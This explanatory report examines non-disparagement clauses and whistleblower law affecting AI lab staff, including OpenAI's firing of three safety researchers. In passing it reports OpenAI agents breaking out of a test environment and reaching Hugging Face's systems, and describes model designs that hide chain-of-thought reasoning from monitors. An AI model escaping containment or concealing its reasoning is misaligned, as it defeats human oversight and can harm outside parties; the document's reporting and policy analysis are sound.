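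Severance agreements still keep some information from the public. Companies usually offer them to people they have dismissed or laid off, and that group is likely to include employees who clashed with their managers over safety. It will also include people with a grudge and a partial view of why they lost their jobs, so their criticism needs more checking than most. Three months' pay is a much stronger inducement to someone who has just lost their job than to someone with millions of dollars in vested shares.

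### What Anthropic said in 2024

Anthropic's clauses became public in the summer of 2024, soon after OpenAI's. Oliver Habryka, who runs an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that he had private information and was confident that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had decided this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement could say so, and that the company would not enforce it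 against people who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden them to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic then said it did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone was now free to reveal them. It released the former employee, who nonetheless thought Anthropic had not behaved especially badly, from the whole agreement.

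Anthropic did not say how many people had signed. One person who left in mid-2023 said the company had never offered them such an agreement. A current employee had read their contract carefully and found no such terms, but that is weak evidence because employees see severance terms only when they leave.

Readers also asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the old clauses against criticism unrelated to safety. McCandlish's statement left that unclear, and Anthropic said it would continue to honour its existing obligations, such as those under mutual agreements.

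### Whether Anthropic has kept its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its public document on how it manages the risks of its models. In it, the company commits not to impose non-disparagement terms that could "impede or discourage" employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the signatory must remain free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The February 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, keeps this commitment.

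The promise covers only "safety concerns", which the passage does not define. A former Anthropic researcher who said the company should not be doing military work, as Liguori said of Google, could not be sure of being covered. Someone who wanted to criticise how Anthropic treats its staff would have even less reason to rely on the promise.

A policy is also easier to change than a contract. Anthropic published eight versions of this one between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic has committed to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders would notice if the promise were removed, while DeepMind's staff have no such public text to cite.

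Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose to report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, wants to clarify how these rules fit with Anthropic's other internal policies and what legal basis the company has for calling such reports protected.

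### What labs need to keep secret

Labs have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, and says it may redact parts of them to meet legal duties, protect trade secrets and personal privacy, or withhold information that someone could use to cause harm. For example, if testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, an employee who publishes the prompt as a warning also shows others how to get that explanation.

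A confidentiality agreement is enough to protect sensitive information, even when it appears in criticism. For instance, saying "Larkfield's filter against biological weapons is easy to get past" would show attackers where to try, but the agreement would already forbid an employee from saying this because it reveals an unpublished finding.

Anthropic's plans for outside reviewers suggest that a lab can protect sensitive information without a non-disparagement clause. The company intends to give reviewers its Risk Reports with almost nothing redacted. They must keep confidential information to themselves but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment. Reviewers are also easier to trust than disgruntled former employees, because the company selects them and they have professional reputations to protect. Still,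 Anthropic is prepared to share its most sensitive risk analysis with only a promise of confidentiality.

The same reasoning applies to its staff, at least 200 of whom are to see the unredacted reports. If one of them thought the public version left out something important, they could say so without revealing what it was, unless a ban on criticism stopped them.

Employers have a better argument for protecting their reputations. In the 2024 discussion of Anthropic, a participant who had their own start-up pointed out that a company often can't explain why it dismissed someone without exposing details about other employees or inviting a lawsuit, so the former employee's account goes unanswered. Confidentiality clauses don't solve this, because that account may consist entirely of personal experience and opinion. But the participant's example of a severance letter bans "false, disparaging or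 derogatory statements". Banning only false statements would deal with much of the problem, while "disparaging" and "derogatory" also cover true ones.

Spider's Web raises the related objection that criticising the company does not make an employee an impartial judge. They may misjudge the risk, lack the business context or simply oppose a lawful decision. These are reasons to check what critics say, and the company is usually well placed to reply. Banning criticism distorts what the public hears, because people who can share only good news will tend to make the company look better than they think it is.

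Non-disparagement clauses are easiest to justify in mutual settlements. When a company and an employee settle a dispute, each may want the other to promise to stop talking about it. A researcher whose managers have called their work poor may value that promise as much as the company does. Confidentiality alone would not be enough, because either side could still criticize the other without revealing confidential information. The agreement could still exempt safety concerns and allow both sides to disclose that it exists.

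There is also a case for banning disparagement during employment. Managers may share less with staff who could take any disagreement to the press, and a company has to be able to make a contested decision and carry on. Google seems to have limited its ban for new hires to their time at the company, which makes it difficult to argue that it needs the lifetime ban in older contracts.

### Bans on criticism, by company

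| Company | When signed | What it forbids | How long | What is at stake | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (some UK staff) | On joining, as a condition of employment | Criticism of Google; by Kirsch's account, with no exemption for protected disclosures | No end date | Possible legal action; no known link to vested equity | Google says it will not enforce the clause against leavers. For new hires, the ban ends when they leave. Google had not amended older contracts by early November 2026. |
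| Anthropic | On leaving, in some severance agreements; on joining, in some contracts outside the US | Criticism of Anthropic; in at least one case, also mentioning the agreement | For life, by Habryka's account of one agreement | Severance pay; Anthropic says never vested equity | Anthropic began removing the terms in June 2024. Its policy now rules out clauses that stop people raising safety concerns. It still honours mutual agreements. |
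| OpenAI | On leaving, until May 2024 | Criticism of OpenAI, even if true, and revealing the terms | For life | Vested equity and access to share sales | OpenAI dropped the clause in May 2024 and said it was releasing former staff, except those with mutual agreements. |

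## Which of these agreements the law will enforce, and which disclosures it protects

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's exit agreements or on the lifetime ban in Google DeepMind's contracts. Employees deciding whether they are free to speak have to rely on general contract law, which leaves much unsettled, and on whistleblower statutes. A statute overrides the contract where it applies, but most of these statutes protect reports to officials about lawbreaking, whereas much of what worries lab staff is legal.

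### Silence in return for equity already earned

In American and English law, a promise normally binds a person only if they get something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Former OpenAI staff could argue that their promise of silence doesn't bind them because all they got for it was equity they had already earned.

OpenAI's best answer is that holders never owned their vested units outright, because the holding company's agreement let it cancel the units of anyone who did not sign a release. On that view, OpenAI gave up a real power when it let people keep their units.

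This answer is stronger for the release of claims than for the ban on criticism. Staff had accepted in advance that they would have to give up the right to sue, but the agreement did not mention criticism. It let OpenAI decide which release was acceptable, but courts generally expect a company to use such a power in good faith. A court might strike out the non-disparagement clause and enforce the rest, leaving the former employee free to criticise OpenAI but unable to sue it.

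A careful company could usually avoid the problem by paying a modest sum on top of the equity, because courts rarely ask whether a payment was big enough. OpenAI might even have argued that it was offering access to future share sales, which holders had no right to join.

An employee could also challenge the way OpenAI obtained the signature. California courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning that one side had little real choice and the result is harshly one-sided. A seven-day deadline to sign, with most of a family's wealth at risk, is good evidence of the lack of choice, and a permanent ban on true criticism looks one-sided. But a person who signs under pressure has to object fairly soon. If someone kept the units, sold them in a later tender offer and challenged the promise years afterwards, a court might treat them as having accepted the deal.

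California's employment statutes offer only limited help. An employer there may not make staff sign a release of legal claims to get wages it owes them, but vested equity may not count as wages. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages. OpenAI's profit units were not options, so whether they count as wages is still unsettled. Since 2022 California has also required exit agreements that restrict speech about the workplace to let staff discuss conduct they have reason to think unlawful. That would not help a researcher who thinks a lawful model release was reckless.

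A company can enforce a promise of silence that it has paid for. In March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to stop promoting her memoir about the company, because she had signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. The order was provisional and did not stop her publisher from selling the book. She testified to a US Senate subcommittee the following month. OpenAI's agreements also sent disputes to private arbitration, so a former employee who won might have set no public precedent.

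### Promises made on joining

DeepMind's clause is harder to attack for lack of consideration, because staff got a job in return for signing, so they would have to rely on other protections. If a company asks an English court to block a publication before trial, the court must give weight to freedom of expression, and it usually has to think that the company is likely to win. But in 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the *Telegraph* from publishing misconduct allegations against a businessman, partly because the people who made them had signed settlement agreements after taking independent legal advice. A standard clause that a new hire signs without advice or separate payment is a weaker basis for such an order.

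Google's assurance that it will not enforce the clause against leavers may also have some legal force. Under the English doctrine of promissory estoppel, a company that promises not to use a right generally can't enforce it against someone who has relied on the promise. A former employee who published criticism after the announcement would have a good argument for this protection. But the company can usually restore its rights by giving reasonable notice, so people who have not yet spoken could lose the protection.

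### The securities rule and the 2024 complaint

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues explain that a company can break the rule without having stopped anyone. OpenAI's public defence, that it had never carried out its threat, would therefore count for little under this rule.

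The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC's chair in a letter to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms had no exemption for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures.

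The 2024 General Release exempted reports to government agencies, so the complaint was probably stronger against OpenAI's other agreements, or against the waiver of awards, than against that document. The SEC is not known to have brought a case. It investigates confidentially and often closes inquiries without an announcement, so the lack of a public outcome doesn't show that the complaint was unfounded.

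Rule 21F-17 would be of limited use to a researcher worried about catastrophe. Building a dangerous model is not a securities offence, though falsely telling investors that the company had tested it might be. Anthropic's staff gained a related protection when the company listed in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud. Staff at Google and Meta already had this protection, but OpenAI's staff do not have it, at least until their company lists.

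### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry, usually after a scandal, and has mostly protected reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the result with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body.

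State law has the same gap. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees who report breaches of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company, and it forbids policies that prevent such reports, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, pointed out that a new law protecting AI staff only when they reported lawbreaking would therefore add almost nothing in California.

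Such protection exists elsewhere. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only by government employees. Railway workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws usually focus on lawbreaking, with New York as the exception. Bullock and Arnold cite Illinois, whose statute uses nearly the same phrase as the federal one. A lab researcher in New York may therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

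Trade-secret law has a similar limit. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who sends internal test results to an agency about a danger that breaks no law can't rely on that immunity.

One proposed remedy was to protect staff who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would reward companies for writing weak policies, since a lab that made no commitments could not break any. They preferred a test based on how serious and how likely the danger is.

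### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses both approaches. It protects staff who report breaches of the Act, and it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A lab that ignores its own framework may therefore be breaking the law, in which case the Act would protect staff who report it. The compliance requirement also gives labs a reason to keep their frameworks vague, as Bullock and Arnold feared.

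The Act also protects staff who report a danger, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face attack was a cyberattack of this kind, but it killed nobody and is not known to have caused anywhere near $1 billion of damage.

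These provisions cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*. Most employees at a lab are therefore not covered. An engineer who trains models, or a recruiter who sees an alarming document, may have to rely on section 1102.5 instead and show a suspected breach of law.

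Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with power to investigate the problem. The list does not include the press or California's Office of Emergency Services, although the Act makes that office responsible for collecting reports of critical safety incidents.

Under SB 53, a developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a protected disclosure (quoted in Counsel Stack), so even presenting such a term to a covered employee is a breach. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that employers must also tell staff about their rights. This addresses a problem illustrated by DeepMind's clause, which is that people obey terms no court would enforce because nobody has told them the terms are unenforceable.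 Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, and a court can award legal fees to an employee who sues successfully, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

### Section 43J of the UK Employment Rights Act

British law defines what staff may report more broadly. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure if they reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrong. These include crimes, breaches of legal duty, and danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. The Act also covers former workers.

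Section 43J makes any agreement between worker and employer void "in so far as" it purports to stop a protected disclosure. The section doesn't void the whole clause, so a ban on criticism can still bind DeepMind's staff when they say something the Act doesn't protect, such as a moral objection to military contracts.

Whether the Act protects a disclosure depends partly on who receives it. The conditions are lightest for a report to the employer. A worker can also report to a "prescribed person", a person or body officially listed for particular subjects, such as the Health and Safety Executive for workplace safety or the Information Commissioner for data protection. The worker must then reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and that the subject is one for which the recipient is listed. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects assigned to one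 of the other bodies.

Disclosures to anyone else, including journalists, have to meet stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the allegation, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to expect retaliation or the concealment of evidence. This last requirement doesn't apply if the failure is exceptionally serious.

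### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since August 2026 Article 87 of the AI Act has extended it to breaches of that Act. It covers an unusually wide range of people, including employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. Someone who left a lab's Paris office years ago would be protected when reporting breaches they learned of there. The national laws that carry out the directive generally don't cover a lab's staff in London or San Francisco.

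To be protected under the directive, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach, not only a danger. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as plain illegality. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. A researcher can therefore often express a worry about danger as a worry about a missing or inadequate assessment.

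Staff can report a breach to the authorities without first telling their employer. They can go public if they have reported it to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it properly. Contracts cannot waive these rights, and staff are not liable for disclosing confidential information if they needed to do so to reveal the breach.

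### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would give lab staff nationwide protection designed for their industry. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors in any role, including the engineers and recruiters whom SB 53 leaves out.

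The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, or a manager with power to act. Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

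Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill and work for groups that campaign on the subject, strongly recommend removing the words about an appropriate response. Under the present wording, an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, which no comparable federal statute requires. Even a cosmetic response would give the company a defence. Their objection is especially convincing for frontier labs, which nearly always have some mitigation to point to.

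Under the bill, no contract could waive its protections, and companies could not hold staff to agreements to take retaliation claims to private arbitration first. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not ban companies from putting silencing terms in contracts, so an employee who believed such a term was binding would still say nothing. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17.

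An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. They would have to show only that their report contributed to the company's action. If they won, they would get their job back, twice the back pay owed, and damages including legal costs.

The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, dismisses a researcher on a $300,000 salary, who then spends a year out of work and loses $2 million of unvested shares. Double back pay on salary alone would be $600,000, about 26% of the $2.3 million lost. Damages might make up some of the rest, but courts have often found lost equity too speculative to value. The bill also doesn't cover employees of outside testing organisations, who may see a lab's unreleased models without being its contractors.

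The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

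In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending on 5 November, when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul's objection was enough to block another AI bill in the same way earlier in September, one that would have required emergency shutdown switches. A failed request for unanimous consent is therefore poor evidence of how a full vote would go. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

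The federal bill has no clause displacing state law, so SB 53 would continue alongside it. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House proposal on advanced AI, could affect state law more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the Act in November so that it would displace only state AI laws less stringent than its own rules. SB 53's employee provisions would probably survive under that wording, and section 1102.5 is even less likely to be at risk because it is a general employment law. But the text was still changing, and if the Act contained no employee protections, it would be hard to judge whether a state's were less stringent.

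### One researcher, a regulator and a journalist

Suppose a researcher on Larkfield's training team learns that the company is about to start a very large training run, which no law forbids. From internal test results she concludes that the run has a 5% chance of producing a model that escapes its developers' control and kills many people. She considers sending the results to a government agency or a journalist. The table assumes in each case that she works where the law applies.

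| Law | Does it protect her if she tells a regulator? | Does it protect her if she tells a journalist? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because assessing safety incidents isn't her job. A colleague on the safety team could write to the attorney general. | No |
| SEC rules | Only if she reports a suspected securities breach, such as misleading investors about the run | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if the agency is on the official list for this subject. Otherwise the stiffer conditions apply. | Possibly, under the stiffer conditions |
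| EU directive | Yes, if she reasonably believes the run breaches the AI Act | Only with the same belief, and after an unanswered report or in an emergency |
| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | Yes, if she reasonably believes Larkfield has not responded appropriately to the danger | No |

Her 5% estimate could weaken her claim to protection in Britain. The Act covers a danger that is "likely", which tribunals have read as more probable than not. Larkfield would say that 5% falls far short. She could reply that the test is whether people are likely to be endangered, and that a one-in-twenty chance of mass death endangers them now, just as a driver who runs red lights endangers pedestrians he never hits. Her reading seems the better one, but a tribunal would also want to know how she got from test results to 5%.

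She would also have trouble finding a British regulator to tell. The country has no general AI regulator, and none of the listed bodies obviously covers the danger of a model escaping control. If she wrote to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but is not known to be on the list, she would have to meet the same conditions as for going to a newspaper. But a tribunal deciding whether she acted reasonably must consider whom she told, and telling a government institute used to handling secrets would look more reasonable than telling a reporter.

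In the EU, she could be protected even if the run was lawful, because the directive covers people who make an honest and reasonable mistake. She could report that Larkfield's risk assessment was inadequate and keep her protection even if the authorities later found it sufficient. She would lose that protection if she admitted that the run broke no rule and objected only that the rules were too weak.

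In the United States, no statute described here would protect her for talking to the journalist, no matter how grave the danger or how many officials had ignored her. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, and acknowledge that this would be new in American law. Their proposal would give labs a reason to take internal reports seriously, because an employee whose report was ignored could be protected in going to the press. But it would also leave a single employee to judge when a danger was imminent, and the published test results might help someone misuse the model.

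## Unvested stock, dismissal and career risk: pressures that need no clause

Even if Larkfield, the invented lab, had never asked its researcher to sign a non-disparagement clause, she would have strong reasons to keep quiet about the training run. If she spoke out, she could lose her unvested stock, her job and her access to the models she studies. Speaking out might also lower the value of shares she already owns, put off future employers and anger her friends at the company. She might eventually win compensation for retaliation under whistleblower law, but that law can't help her if a rival lab quietly decides not to interview her.

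### Pressures that end with the job

Unvested stock is often the largest sum at risk. If Larkfield grants the researcher $4 million of stock that vests monthly over four years, each month she stays is worth about $83,000 on top of her salary. If the company also makes new grants every year, someone who plans to resign and then speak can always gain by waiting another month. Some people leave anyway, as Jacob Coxon did when he gave up unvested Anthropic stock. Unvested stock also makes people who stay more careful, because they would forfeit it if they were dismissed.

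In California, a company can generally fire someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. An employer who suspects a leak doesn't have to prove it before firing someone. An employee on a work visa who is fired may also lose the right to stay in the country.

Leaving also ends a safety researcher's access to unreleased models, which are often the whole subject of their work. Outsiders get much less access. METR's researchers had six days in total on site at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A worried employee may reasonably conclude that they can do more good by staying and keeping their criticism internal. This is a respectable reason for silence, and no change to contracts would remove it.

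### Pressures that follow people out

Former employees who still hold shares lose money if criticism lowers the price, and so do former colleagues who hold them. A critic might accept their own loss but still hesitate to impose one on those colleagues.

The job market is also small. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the non-profits that test those models need the companies' permission. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the outside teams it now admits. If a researcher left after a public quarrel and joined one of those teams, their old employer could refuse to let them in. This is one form of the informal power over careers that Beth Barnes described.

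Loyalty is also a pressure, though it is harder to measure. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, one traditional view of whistleblowing holds that employees have a duty to protect their employer from damaging disclosures. Few lab researchers would put it that way, but criticizing a lab's safety work usually means criticizing particular people, some of whom are friends doing their best, and researchers can still feel loyal to them after leaving the lab.

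Staff have some power over the companies too. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs fear their employees will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. This probably protects a large group of critics better than a single critic, since a lab can replace one researcher.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

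Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. All three worked on safety and had posted publicly about their concerns. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, collected some of their recent posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Wang had warned of the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

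The dispute grew out of the internal design of the lab's models, one of its most sensitive subjects. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with co-authors from several labs, arguing that companies should preserve this written reasoning. In the summer of 2026, lab staff were discussing designs that would have models reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one.

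The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. Balesni says that he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Greenblatt was working on under contract. The two men communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

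On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

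The researchers say that they got different reasons, and nothing in writing:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any, and OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. | Using Signal was not approved, but it was not the sole reason. |
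| Korbak | Communicating with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice. | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and never removed it, though she had asked nearly a year earlier. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. | The company had no problem with the access itself. |

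In its first public statement, OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to the company's board and safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information and wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said they were "immensely proud" to have worked at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with outside researchers.

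OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it agreed with the letter on monitoring, and that it would keep working with outside assessors. OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

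Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats then wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They set a deadline of 13 November. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

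### What the two sides agree on

Both sides agree that the dismissals followed an investigation into the handling of information, that some of the researchers used Signal, and that OpenAI counted this against them. By their own accounts, Korbak messaged Greenblatt outside the company's systems, Balesni gave Greenblatt a version of the proposal, and Wang opened an email not meant for her.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether any confidential information left the company and whether the contact with Greenblatt was within the rules. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. The rules may have been unclear, because the researchers say OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. OpenAI has not described the further breach it alleges, so outsiders can't assess it.

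Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. The Information's article gave the company reason to look for a leak, and self-deleting messages prevent an investigator from clearing anyone. The three different reasons may simply reflect three different breaches. OpenAI also tolerated sharp public criticism from Korbak, which is odd if it wanted to punish critics. Balesni has said that part of him wishes it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

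The public evidence fits a heavy-handed leak investigation somewhat better than a purge of critics. Wang's case fits the leak explanation least well. If the company had no problem with her access to the inbox, it must have objected to something else, and nobody has said what. Even if OpenAI is telling the truth when it says it dismissed no one for speaking out, staff could still learn that contact with outside safety groups is dangerous. Posting a general view on AI risk, such as Balesni's 10% estimate, seems to have been safe, but discussing how the company's models work evidently was not.

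### Why an unexplained dismissal may deter more people

OpenAI said that the three employees it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information, and that safety had nothing to do with it. A company would say this whether it had dismissed reckless leakers or troublesome critics, so the statement gives staff almost no help in telling which happened. They have to fall back on what they already believed about their employer.

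Earlier cases give them reason for suspicion. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation, and that the lack of proof sends a message to everyone still at the company. Employees would get the same message even if OpenAI's account were true.

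Uncertainty about which topics are allowed can also keep careful employees from speaking. Suppose an OpenAI employee with $2 million of unvested stock gets a question from an outside evaluator. If the rules clearly allow the topic, she can answer at no risk. If the rules are unclear and she puts the chance of dismissal at 2%, answering has an expected cost of $40,000 in stock alone, with no personal gain to offset it. People who are prepared to break the rules already accept that kind of risk, so vague rules mostly deter people who would have kept to clear ones.

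Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter, and nobody has measured the effect. Mowshowitz noticed that people inside OpenAI had made no public comment on the dismissals. Fear would explain their silence, but they may also have stayed silent because they didn't know the facts.

OpenAI has legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. It may also be wary because Aschenbrenner was told the specific act he was fired for, and repeating it in public made the company look worse. But privacy is a weak argument when the people concerned are asking for the information. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to him with any specific concerns. The company could do that, or let someone independent read the file and publish a conclusion, without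 revealing a model design.

Clearer rules would help, whatever happened in this case. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, except in certain categories. Anthropic researchers therefore know roughly what they can share, although the exceptions include model architectures, the subject that most worried the OpenAI three.

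OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. On 16 November it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring the company in before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

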